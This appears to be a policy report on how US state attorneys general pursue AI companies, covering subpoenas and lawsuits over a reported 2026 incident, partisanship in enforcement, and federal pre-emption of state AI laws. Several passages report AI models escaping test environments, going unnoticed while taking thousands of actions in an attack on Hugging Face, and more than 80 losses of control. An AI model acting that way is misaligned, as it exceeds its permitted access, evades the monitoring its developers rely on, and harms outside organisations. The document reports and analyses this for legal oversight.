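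Outside firms can supply extra lawyers, often in return for a share of the money recovered. They have less reason to take a case like this one, which mainly seeks an order changing how OpenAI tests models and might bring in little money. Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users suit them better because there may be many victims to compensate. An office that depends on outside firms for its big cases will therefore find it easier to bring those lawsuits than ones over how companies test models.

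Small offices can also build on one another's work. In April 2026, Montana's AG, Austin Knudsen, began asking Ford and Stellantis about drivers' data after other states had investigated or sued carmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Montana Leans on Other Car Privacy Probes Into Ford, Stellantis* (2026). Knudsen also signed the August letter to OpenAI. Alabama's subpoena reuses several of that letter's items almost word for word, so the coalition's work evidently saved Marshall's staff some time.

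Copying another office's questions spreads existing knowledge without adding to it. Four of Alabama's 16 requests are built around phrases from a Reuters article or OpenAI's own blog post. Quoting a company's own words is sensible, because the company can't pretend not to understand the question. But it meant that Alabama mostly asked about problems that were already public. The state partly made up for this with very broad requests, including one for all documents about any other time an OpenAI model broke into a computer system.

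If OpenAI complied fully, Alabama might get more data than it could use. According to the Reuters article, OpenAI's tests produced so much data that its own employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The agents took more than 17,000 separate actions in the attack on Hugging Face alone. Alabama asked for documents the way lawyers ask for emails and memos, as images of letter-size pages, with the text in separate files, on a CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive. A lawyer can read a manager's emails in that format, but working out from the agents' logs why nobody noticed the agents would take an engineer, or an AI model that the state trusts to read the logs.

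None of the 16 requests would let an independent expert test whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Documents can show what went wrong in July, but an attorney general who wants to prevent another escape also needs to know whether the current test environment is secure, and OpenAI's assurances are poor evidence of that.

California is better placed than most states because Bonta's office announced its AI oversight program in February 2026, five months before the attack. The program may have helped his staff understand what OpenAI told them and ask for more, but they can't analyze incidents that OpenAI won't describe.

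An office without engineers could easily misread the available counts. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control and sent 100 notices to outside organizations. According to a September news report, it was also one of two companies dealing with tens of thousands of incidents. These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things. One escaped agent might affect five organizations and lead to five notices, and many incidents may involve a model that broke a rule without leaving the company's network. An attorney general has to know which definition OpenAI used before she can tell whether a list of 80 is complete.

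### Whether a lawsuit can change how developers test models

OpenAI began changing its practices before any state announced a subpoena over the attack. The company said it was working with Hugging Face on a forensic investigation and would add stronger safeguards for future training and tests (City & State PA, 2026). In mid-August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

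The AGs' letter may have contributed to the slowdown, but OpenAI had other reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, the FBI knew about the attack, and its models' behavior had just embarrassed it around the world. The states don't deserve credit for the whole change, but they could have influenced it without yet using their legal powers.

OpenAI can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, but it would need a judge's permission to stop obeying a court order. This is the best argument for suing a company that has already promised to improve. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a judge has no reason to order what the company is already doing. Bonta would then have to show that the danger continues, which is one reason the full list of incidents matters so much to him.

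A final judgment could take years. California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, also on a public nuisance theory, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. That case was unusually slow, but the Florida case against OpenAI spent more than three months on the question of which court should hear it, and Bonta's claims raise legal questions that no court has answered for AI.

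AI development moves much faster than litigation. When the attack happened, OpenAI was already testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has said was also involved. Four months later, Bonta described the models OpenAI was developing as "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. If OpenAI produced a new leading model every four months and the lawsuit took three years, it would produce nine before the judgment. By then, evidence about the July 2026 test environment would be mostly of historical interest.

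The delay affects what Bonta should ask for. OpenAI has presumably already fixed the flaw that the models exploited, so ordering a fix would be useless. An order to run no test without working monitoring, report every escape within days and let outside experts check the test environment would still make sense for future models. It would also require more work from Bonta's office, which would have to read the reports and notice if OpenAI stopped sending them.

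Florida's request for a temporary injunction could produce an order much sooner. But the judge would have to rule with less evidence, and judges are reluctant to restrict a company's main business before a trial.

Lawsuits can also influence companies that nobody has sued. On October 14, eight states filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI over the way it marketed ChatGPT. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan interpreted the cases as a sign that attorneys general are newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. A rival's lawyers can read California's complaint on the day Bonta files it and advise the company to check its own test environment. A check costs far less than defending a similar case, so some of the lawsuit's effect on testing may come years before a verdict.

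A settlement is probably the quickest way for California to get binding terms. OpenAI would want to end the case before it sells shares, or soon afterwards, and Bonta may not want to risk losing on an untested theory of public nuisance. In settlement talks, he would have some of the leverage he had during the 2025 restructuring, and he could ask for prompt reporting of escaped models, which he didn't get then.

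## Party and the choice of targets

When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the company complained that the state had singled it out. The evidence people cite for partisan enforcement often has another explanation. Party politics is still an obvious motive to suspect when an attorney general (AG) singles out a company, because nearly every AG is a Democrat or a Republican and many win office with their party's money.

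AGs often sue presidents of the other party. They also send letters to companies and bring cases against them without anyone from the other party joining. Neither practice shows that an AG treats companies unfairly. Selective enforcement, which means choosing targets for who they are rather than what they did, is unfair. The test for it is whether the AG would have acted against a friendlier company that did the same thing.

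Suppose ten Democratic AGs sue Larkspur, the invented company that lied about testing its AI tutor. If they would have sued any company for that lie, the suit isn't selective, even though no Republican joined. But a suit by 40 AGs from both parties would be selective if they sued Larkspur because its founder is widely disliked and ignored a popular rival that ran the same advertisements.

A defendant who claims selective prosecution in federal court generally has to show that officials spared others in a similar position and had an improper motive. Companies can rarely show this about a state attorney general, because they don't know which inquiries she dropped.

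### Lawsuits against the federal government

Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, keeps a database of the lawsuits that groups of states bring against the federal government. *AG Power Play* (2025), a guide to attorney general elections by the lobbying firm HB Strategies, gives his counts as 20 under the elder President Bush, 42 under Clinton, 76 under the younger Bush, 80 under Obama and 160 in Trump's first term, an increase from 5 a year to 40.

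State AGs mostly sue administrations of the other party. Democratic AGs filed 155 of the 159 AG suits (97 percent) against Trump's first administration, according to Cronkite News (2025). Under Biden, Republican AGs filed 122 of 130 (94 percent). Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) cites a lower tally of 138 suits for Trump's first term, and at least 115 for the first year and a half of his second.

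Party can matter more than the state's own interests in these cases. Farnsworth and Linford report in *Judicial Federalism* that when Maryland led a suit in May 2026 over limits on federal student loans, the Democratic governors of Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which both had Republican attorneys general, joined it themselves.

A case brought for partisan reasons can still be strong. By Farnsworth and Linford's count, Democratic AGs won 83 percent of their cases against Trump's first administration, and Republican AGs won 74 percent of theirs against Biden's. AGs can often choose a court where they expect a sympathetic judge, which probably raises both figures, but many of the suits evidently had merit. Party loyalty seems to determine which unlawful policies an AG challenges.

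Lawsuits against the Trump administration can still leave states with fewer lawyers to police companies. California had filed or joined 67 such suits within 15 months of Trump's return to office, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*. The state also set aside $25 million for this litigation. Chris Toth, who used to run the national association of attorneys general, told Bloomberg Government that attorneys general were moving away from routine enforcement and toward the political whims of their bases.

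### What Supreme Court briefs show

AGs also reveal their alliances in amicus briefs, in which someone outside a case advises the court on how to decide it. Signing another state's brief requires almost no resources. Lemos and Quinn (2015), in *Litigating State Interests*, collected AGs' briefs to the Supreme Court from its 1979 to 2013 terms. Using a final set of 989 briefs, they tested whether the AGs who signed together looked like a random draw from all AGs in office.

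For each AG and term, they calculated

z = (R − P) / (s / √n)

where R is the share of Republicans among the AG's co-signers, P is the share among all AGs then in office, s is the standard deviation of party membership, and n is the number of co-signers. A value near zero is what a party-blind draw would produce. A value above 1.96 means that the co-signers were more Republican than chance would normally make them, and a value below −1.96 means that they were more Democratic.

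For the first twenty years, the party mix of the coalitions was generally indistinguishable from that of random draws. After 2000 the coalitions became more partisan, mainly on the Republican side. In seven terms between 2003 and 2013, the average Republican attorney general's co-signers were more Republican than chance would explain. The average Democrat's co-signers were never more Democratic than chance would explain, and in 2009 they were more Republican than expected by chance.

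States took opposite sides in only about 6 percent of the cases in which any state filed a brief. Much of the new partisanship came from cases in which Republicans filed together and Democrats stayed out.

Party also explained less about which AGs signed together than the signatures might suggest. A state's allies changed little when its AG's office passed from one party to the other. Democratic AGs in six fairly conservative states, including Kentucky and Oklahoma, had come to sign with Republicans more often than chance would explain. An AG's choice of allies may therefore depend more on the state's voters than on the AG's party.

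The data stop in 2013, and AGs' elections have become more hostile since. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (Lemos and Young, 2018) describes how the two parties' AG associations announced in 2017 that they would begin campaigning against each other's incumbents. The associations together spent about $10 million on one race that year. An AG may find it harder to work on a case with colleagues whose party is paying to defeat her.

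### Why suits against companies may differ

State attorneys general's cases against companies have been much less partisan than their cases against the federal government. In 2019, Baggaley and others at the watchdog group Good Jobs First counted 644 multistate cases against companies over two decades that had brought in more than $100 billion, and called them a long-standing bipartisan practice. Nolette also found that suits against corporations were largely bipartisan, while attorneys general split by party over whether federal agencies should regulate more.

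Provost's work on consumer cases is more informative because he adjusted for other possible causes. As Lemos and Young summarize it, an AG's party had no significant effect on whether she joined a case, but the number of consumer groups in her state did. The ideology of the state's citizens had an effect only when the defendant was a Fortune 500 company.

There are good reasons to expect suits against companies to be less partisan than suits against the federal government. An AG who sues a president of her own party attacks its leader, whereas most companies don't belong to a party. Suits against Washington also often pit states against each other, because some want to keep the policy that others are trying to overturn, but no state wants chatbots to encourage its teenagers to harm themselves. Finally, companies can pay settlements, so an AG who stays out of a 30-state settlement for partisan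 reasons mostly deprives her own state of money.

A bipartisan coalition isn't proof that a case is fair. AGs of both parties may join because a settlement has already been offered. They would have less to gain from joining a case about the internal testing of AI models, which might not lead to any payment, so party could matter more in such a case.

The difference also shrinks when a company does seem aligned with a party. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in his administration. An AG who sues xAI knows that many voters will see the suit as one against Musk.

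### AI actions by party

The table lists prominent state actions on AI from July 2025 to November 2026.

| Date | Action | Target | Who acted | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Inquiry into chatbots' answers about Trump | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Missouri | Republican |
| August 2025 | Letter on chatbots and children | AI companies generally | 44 AGs | Both |
| December 2025 | Letter on harmful chatbot answers | 13 companies | 42 AGs | Both |
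| January 2026 | Investigation of sexual images made with Grok | xAI | California | Democratic |
| January 2026 | Letter on the same images | xAI | 35 AGs | Both |
| May 2026 | Letter on OpenAI's share offering | OpenAI | Montana and nine other states | Republican-led |
| June 2026 | Lawsuit over ChatGPT's dangers | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Florida | Republican |
| June 2026 | Subpoena on advertising and user engagement | OpenAI | New York, for 42 states | Both, Democratic-led |
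| August 2026 | Letter on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | 15 AGs | Republican |
| August 2026 | Subpoena over the attack | OpenAI | Alabama | Republican |
| October 2026 | Lawsuit over ChatGPT's advice and effect on children | OpenAI, Altman | Texas | Republican |
| November 2026 | Lawsuit over the attack | OpenAI | California | Democratic |

Neither party holds 42 AG offices, so a letter with 42 signatures has to be bipartisan. It matters more that so many AGs of both parties agreed to sign, which they did over chatbots that endanger children and sexual images of people who hadn't consented. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) likewise found that AGs worked across party lines on AI in 2025, while Democrats formed their own coalitions against the Trump administration. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported that bipartisan coalitions on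 AI continued in the first half of 2026. AGs of both parties have also resisted federal attempts to override state AI laws.

The smaller coalitions dealt with narrower corporate matters. In the May 2026 letter, Montana's AG, Austin Knudsen, and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. They worried about reported dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a personal stake. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports their argument that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through pooled investments.

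An AG has a duty to care about state pensions, but the argument applies equally to SpaceX, which listed its shares in the first half of 2026. Musk was on both sides of the deal when SpaceX took over xAI that February. A few days before the AGs wrote, an investor group had asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings too. An AG who raised the danger to pensioners from OpenAI but not from SpaceX would need to explain why.

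### The odds of fifteen Republicans

The August 2026 letter looks like the clearest case of partisanship, because all 15 signers were Republicans. At the start of the year, there were 27 Republican and 24 Democratic AGs, counting the District of Columbia's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways to the State Attorneys General* (2025). Suppose someone drew 15 of these 51 names at random. The first name would be Republican with a chance of 27 in 51, the next with a chance of 26 in 50, and so on:

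P = 27/51 × 26/50 × … × 13/37 = C(27,15) / C(51,15) ≈ 0.0000055

A party-blind draw would produce 15 out of 15 about 5 times in a million. On average, it would contain about eight Republicans. Lemos and Quinn's formula gives this result a z of about 3.6, above their threshold of 1.96.

Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the letter's all-Republican signatures, even if the letter drew attention only because it was so one-sided and AGs send many letters. If AGs sent a thousand letters with 15 signatures each, the chance that a party-blind process would make any of them all Republican would be about half a percent.

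The calculation does not show, however, why only Republicans signed. It treats the signatures as 15 separate draws, when a single decision could have determined the party of every signer. The letter is on the letterhead of Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird. If she sent the draft only to fellow Republicans, only Republicans could have signed, whatever anyone thought of OpenAI.

It also doesn't show whether OpenAI deserved the letter. The strongest evidence that it did comes from Democratic attorneys general. California's Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the same attack, a much more serious step than the Republicans' letter, and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings subpoenaed the company. Two Democrats would be unlikely to pursue a grievance that Republicans had invented.

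### Innocent explanations for a one-party letter

The most likely innocent explanation is that AGs work with the people they know. Bloomberg Government reports that AGs planning suits against the federal government divide the work in virtual meetings and pick targets at party conventions. Benjamin Flowers, who was Ohio's solicitor general under a Republican AG, told the outlet that many lawyers in these offices already know each other from law school, clerkships and groups such as the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Bird's letter went out 13 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, and an office in a hurry will probably call its usual partners first.

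Democrats also had less need for a letter. Bonta has said his office was engaged with the incident from the start, and Jennings already had a right to regular meetings with OpenAI. The 42-state subpoena that New York's Democratic AG served in June covered OpenAI's models and internal policies. Some Democrats may also have disliked the demand that OpenAI stop testing its models' hacking ability.

The partisan explanation also has problems. Iowa Attorney General Bird and the other signers of the letter acted against an American AI company even though a president of their own party had warned states not to regulate the industry. OpenAI is also hard to see as a Democratic company. It had given money to the Republican Attorneys General Association, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a main donor to a network that backed Republican candidates in Florida. The letter wasn't a test of party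 loyalty either, because twelve Republican attorneys general, including those of Ohio and Georgia, didn't sign it.

Ambition may explain some of the signatures better than party does. Four of the signers, Steve Marshall of Alabama, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Ken Paxton of Texas, had run for governor or senator that year. But no ambitious Democrat signed, probably because of how the draft circulated.

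### Four companies compared

Republicans and Democrats have acted against OpenAI, both separately and together. This suggests that the actions don't come from one party's grudge, but it doesn't rule out that AGs of both parties like a famous target. OpenAI has the best-known chatbot and its models carried out the best-known attack, so we would expect it to be the most frequent target even if AGs chose fairly.

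Musk's closeness to Republicans makes xAI a better test of whether party matters. Two Democrats, Bonta in California and Kris Mayes in Arizona, announced the first state investigations of the Grok images. Some Republicans signed the letter of the 35, which we would not expect if they were protecting xAI. But a letter commits an AG to far less than an investigation does, so Republicans may still have been gentler with xAI than Democrats were. We can't tell from this case alone, because no other large developer had a scandal quite like it. An AG who treated xAI more harshly than OpenAI over sexual images might simply have been responding to what Grok did.

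Anthropic's conduct is the most comparable to OpenAI's. By the time the 15 Republicans wrote their letter, both developers had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, but the letter went only to OpenAI and doesn't mention Anthropic. None of the actions in the table targets Anthropic alone, though both chatbot letters of 2025 went to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

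Conduct can explain why OpenAI was pursued and Anthropic wasn't, because only OpenAI's models were known at the time to have escaped unprompted. Party is a poor explanation, because the Democrats who pursued OpenAI over the attack also left Anthropic out of those cases. An attorney general who wanted to show that she treats companies equally could send Anthropic the same questions about its models' escapes that she sent OpenAI, without accusing it of anything.

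Attorneys general (AGs) from both parties have taken action against Meta. In 2023, a bipartisan group of 33 state AGs sued it over Instagram's effects on young people. In 2025, Paxton, then Texas's Republican AG, opened an investigation into whether Meta had misled children by presenting its chatbots as mental health tools. Meta has given six-figure sums to both parties' AG associations, but if the donations bought any leniency, it wasn't enough to prevent the lawsuit.

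### Missouri's inquiry into answers about Trump

The July 2025 inquiry by Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, is the best example of selective enforcement involving AI. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey, a Republican, wrote to the developers of those four chatbots (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). He suggested that they might have deceived Missouri's consumers and demanded internal records on how they shaped their chatbots' answers. He didn't write to xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, reportedly ranked Trump first.

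Although Bailey in one sense chose his targets by what they did, his choice depended on which politician the chatbot's answer favored, and consumer protection law doesn't recognize that difference. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and it is very hard to believe that he would have written to a company whose chatbot put Biden last.

Bailey could reply that a company deceives its customers if it advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly tunes it against one party. That theory would be legitimate if he had evidence of secret tuning. To apply it evenly, he would also have had to ask xAI why Grok ranked Trump first.

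An inquiry like this can do harm even if it never reaches court. A developer that fears another letter may train its chatbot to flatter whichever politicians control the attorneys general's offices. The inquiry also gives companies a reason to distrust better-founded requests. If Missouri's attorney general later asked Google for records of a dangerous safety failure, Google's lawyers could point to the letter about Trump and argue that the office was acting politically again.

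Courts offer some protection when an AG punishes speech. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Paxton's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, finding that he had probably been retaliating for its critical reporting on Musk's platform X. An AI company could make a similar argument about its chatbot's opinions, though courts have not settled how far those opinions count as the company's own speech.

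Bailey resigned later in 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI. There is no evidence that the chatbot letters helped him get the job. But his move shows that an AG can advance through presidential appointment as well as election, and an AG seeking appointment has to please the president rather than the electorate. Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, signed the August 2026 letter about the Hugging Face attack, which was a much better use of the office than the chatbot letters.

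### Whether rivalry between the parties widens coverage

Partisan attorneys general might police companies better as a group than individually. If those from each party closely watch the companies that lean toward the other party, few companies will face only friendly attorneys general.

Enforcement is more even across companies when AGs come from both parties. Suppose each AG has a 60 percent chance of acting on a violation by a company her party dislikes, and a 30 percent chance if her party likes the company. With one AG from each party, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72 percent, whichever party dislikes the company. With two Democrats, the chance is 84 percent for a company Democrats dislike but only 51 percent for one they like.

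It does much less for a company that neither party dislikes. If each of two AGs has only a 20 percent chance of acting against the company, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the AGs decide independently, but one AG's lawsuit often prompts another's. Companies can try to avoid being disliked by either party by giving to both parties' AG associations, as Google, Amazon and Meta have.

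Partisan rivalry should also be a better check on chatbots than on models still in testing. If the AG in the developer's home state does nothing about a dangerous experiment, an AG from the other party in a distant state may know too little about it to step in.

Partisan enforcement also carries a risk that the calculation leaves out. Lemos and Young warn that if judges and legislators come to see AGs' lawsuits as bitterly partisan, they may restrict AGs' power to bring them. The restrictions would also apply to AGs who had chosen their cases fairly.

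### The party balance after November 2026

A Democrat won the Texas AG race in November 2026, three months after Troutman Pepper Locke's review of the AG races described the state as "structurally safe Republican territory." Democrats also took the AG's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio, and Alaska's incoming Democratic governor named a new AG, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). If no other office changed parties, the balance will move from 27 Republicans and 24 Democrats to 30 Democrats and 21 Republicans. About seven in ten Americans will live in a state with a Democratic AG.

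These totals understate the change's importance for AI. From January 2027, Democrats will be the AGs of California, Delaware and Texas, the states where the leading developers are based or incorporated. The officials best placed to get information from inside these companies will therefore no longer come from rival parties. Republicans who think a home-state AG is sparing an ally will have to investigate from outside those states.

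Republican efforts may shift toward Florida. EconoTimes' *Democrats Win Five GOP-Leaning Attorney General Offices, Shifting Legal Power* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report that conservative legal leaders were turning to Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, after losing the Texas office. Uthmeier is already suing OpenAI, but his state's legal department is about a third the size of Texas's.

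Bipartisan coalitions could still become more common. Swain Wood, a lawyer who used to work for a Democratic AG and now advises companies on dealing with AGs, expects more of them on economic issues. NPR notes that the new Democratic AGs won in competitive states and will probably face hard re-election campaigns, which gives them a reason to choose popular cases that both parties support. They will also hear from local businesses that want them to do less.

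The election will help test whether the August letter was partisan, because three of the 15 offices that signed it, Iowa's, Kansas's and Texas's, are changing parties. Lemos and Quinn found that such changes had little effect on whom a state joined in its briefs. If the new AGs keep demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack, their predecessors' letter will look less partisan. If they drop the matter, their reasons will be harder to interpret. In Texas, Nathan Johnson plans to reassess cases that Paxton began and to rebuild a staff depleted by high turnover, so he might drop a sound case because he has nobody to work on it.

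## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The attorneys general (AGs) who take office in January 2027 can enforce a state AI law only while it remains in effect. Since 2025, President Trump and Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override such laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no override, but Colorado had repealed the core of its AI law and agreed to temporarily pause enforcement of the replacement.

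Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can expressly override a state law by statute. A judge can also infer pre-emption if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state rules.

A federal statute can set either a ceiling on how strict state rules may be or a floor that they may exceed. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and a state requires reports within 3. The state's stricter deadline is void if the federal requirement is a ceiling but stands if it is a floor.

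### Why a company may prefer one federal rule

A developer that operates nationwide can be sued by every AG in the country. Suppose each of 51 AGs, including the District of Columbia's, has a 5 percent chance of suing over some practice, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one sues is 1 − 0.95^51, or about 93 percent. If a single federal agency with a 30 percent chance of suing replaces them all, the company's risk falls from about 93 to 30 percent, even though the agency is six times as likely to sue as any one AG. In practice, AGs often follow each other, so the 93 percent figure is too high, but a company that is sued might then face 42 of them at once.

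A weak federal rule can suit a company better than no federal rule, because the states stay free to act if Congress does nothing. A statute that requires a developer to publish a safety plan it already publishes adds very little work for the developer, and legislators can cite it to justify taking power away from the states.

Companies also have more defensible reasons to want a federal override. State laws can use different definitions and deadlines, and a small developer may struggle to pay lawyers to track them all.

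OpenAI made its preference for federal rules clear when it opposed California's SB 1047.

Anthropic has drafted a federal AI bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company has also funded a network that opposes a federal freeze on state action without adequate safeguards. That position is compatible with Anthropic's bill only if the bill has such safeguards, and the advocates thought it didn't.

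### What a president can do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would work only on challenging these laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither step repeals a state law by itself. A lawsuit can end a state law only if a judge rules against the law, and losing a grant only gives the state a reason to change the law itself. The state can also challenge the funding condition in court if Congress never authorized it.

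| Who acts | What they can do to a state AI law | What they had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Order federal lawyers to sue and agencies to withhold some grants | Ordered both |
| Justice Department | Ask a judge to strike the law down | Joined a lawsuit against Colorado |
| Federal agencies | Pre-empt the law, but only with power that Congress gave them | Proposed a policy statement |
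| Federal judges | Suspend the law or strike it down | Refused to suspend a California law, and paused enforcement in Colorado by agreement |
| Congress | Override the law by statute | Passed nothing |

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. In a policy statement, an agency mostly tells the public how it interprets the law, and a judge is free to interpret the law differently.

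Even without a federal AI statute, the task force can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

Even the administration's own process was slow. Before a state law can be blocked, the Commerce Department must identify it and refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). The Commerce Department was due to publish its list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026, but still hadn't done so in late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

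### From a ten-year ban to a fight over wording

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them into a budget bill. Forty attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

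By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump supported them the next day, but legislators left the provision out of the final bill. The executive order followed within days.

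According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House told Congress in March 2026 that states shouldn't regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon." The statute it wanted would still let states enforce general child-protection laws.

The next proposals paired limits on state laws with some federal regulation. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought the act could override three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).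 One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The two representatives' next bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors.

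If the word "new" is read literally, California could keep the safety plans and incident reports it already requires, but couldn't restore the outside audits that its legislators dropped under industry pressure in 2025. The exception for minors would push attorneys general further toward the chatbot cases they already prefer.

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan called for a floor instead, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

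Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their bills will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes this division of power will lead to light regulation that both sides can accept. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were already discussing an AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

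A stalemate is at least as likely. State laws remain in force while Congress argues, so Democrats have little reason to accept a federal ceiling that would bar stricter state rules. Trump has called for "one Federal Standard", which a federal floor wouldn't create because states could still go further.

### Whom the attorneys general were defending

In a November 2025 letter, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to block state AI laws. A group of 24 attorneys general also wrote to the Federal Communications Commission after Trump's order directed the agency to consider overriding state rules with a national disclosure standard for AI models.

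The attorneys general who signed in opposition to the moratorium may have been defending their residents, since it would have blocked states from enforcing their AI laws and provided no federal protection instead. But it would also have taken power and publicity away from attorneys general, so one who cared only about the office would have signed too. The Republican signers took a political risk by opposing a president of their own party, which shows that they felt strongly but doesn't show why.

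In a September 2026 letter, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for an AI statute that would leave the states able to oversee the industry. The request suggests that they wanted more than to protect their own offices, since they didn't need a federal law for that. But they didn't offer to give up any power in exchange for one.

Asking AGs to choose between two hypothetical bills would separate the motives better. One is a strict federal law that only a federal agency can enforce. The other is a weak federal law that overrides stricter state rules but that AGs can enforce, as they can the federal law on children's online privacy. An AG who cares mainly about residents should prefer the strict law, and one who cares mainly about the office should prefer the weak one. The test is imperfect because an AG might reject the strict law out of a sincere fear that a president would tell the agency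 not to enforce it.

Weiser told Axios that blocking states from protecting consumers would be a mistake, and he threatened to sue over Trump's order, but he also wanted Colorado's own AI law changed (Axios, *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, 2025). He was partly concerned that the state could lose federal money, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

### How Colorado retreated without being overridden

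Colorado passed the country's first broad state AI law in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a mortgage. Developers and the companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, even if unintentional, and the companies using them also had to assess their effects. The law is the clearest example of how a state responds to federal pressure, although it was not aimed at catastrophic risk.

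Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Governor Polis signed it with reservations, and businesses fought it. In 2025 legislators couldn't agree on changes, so they delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. All of this happened before Trump criticized the law by name in his order.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech and was too vague. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

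This was the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department did not claim pre-emption, and it would struggle to use the same argument against a law requiring safety plans or incident reports, because those duties have nothing to do with race or sex.

No judge has ruled on whether Colorado's law was valid. In a joint motion to pause the case, Weiser said he did "not intend to enforce" the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it, according to StateScoop.

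The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, went further and barred Weiser from enforcing the law or opening an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Its wording isn't limited to xAI, so it seems to protect every company the law covers.

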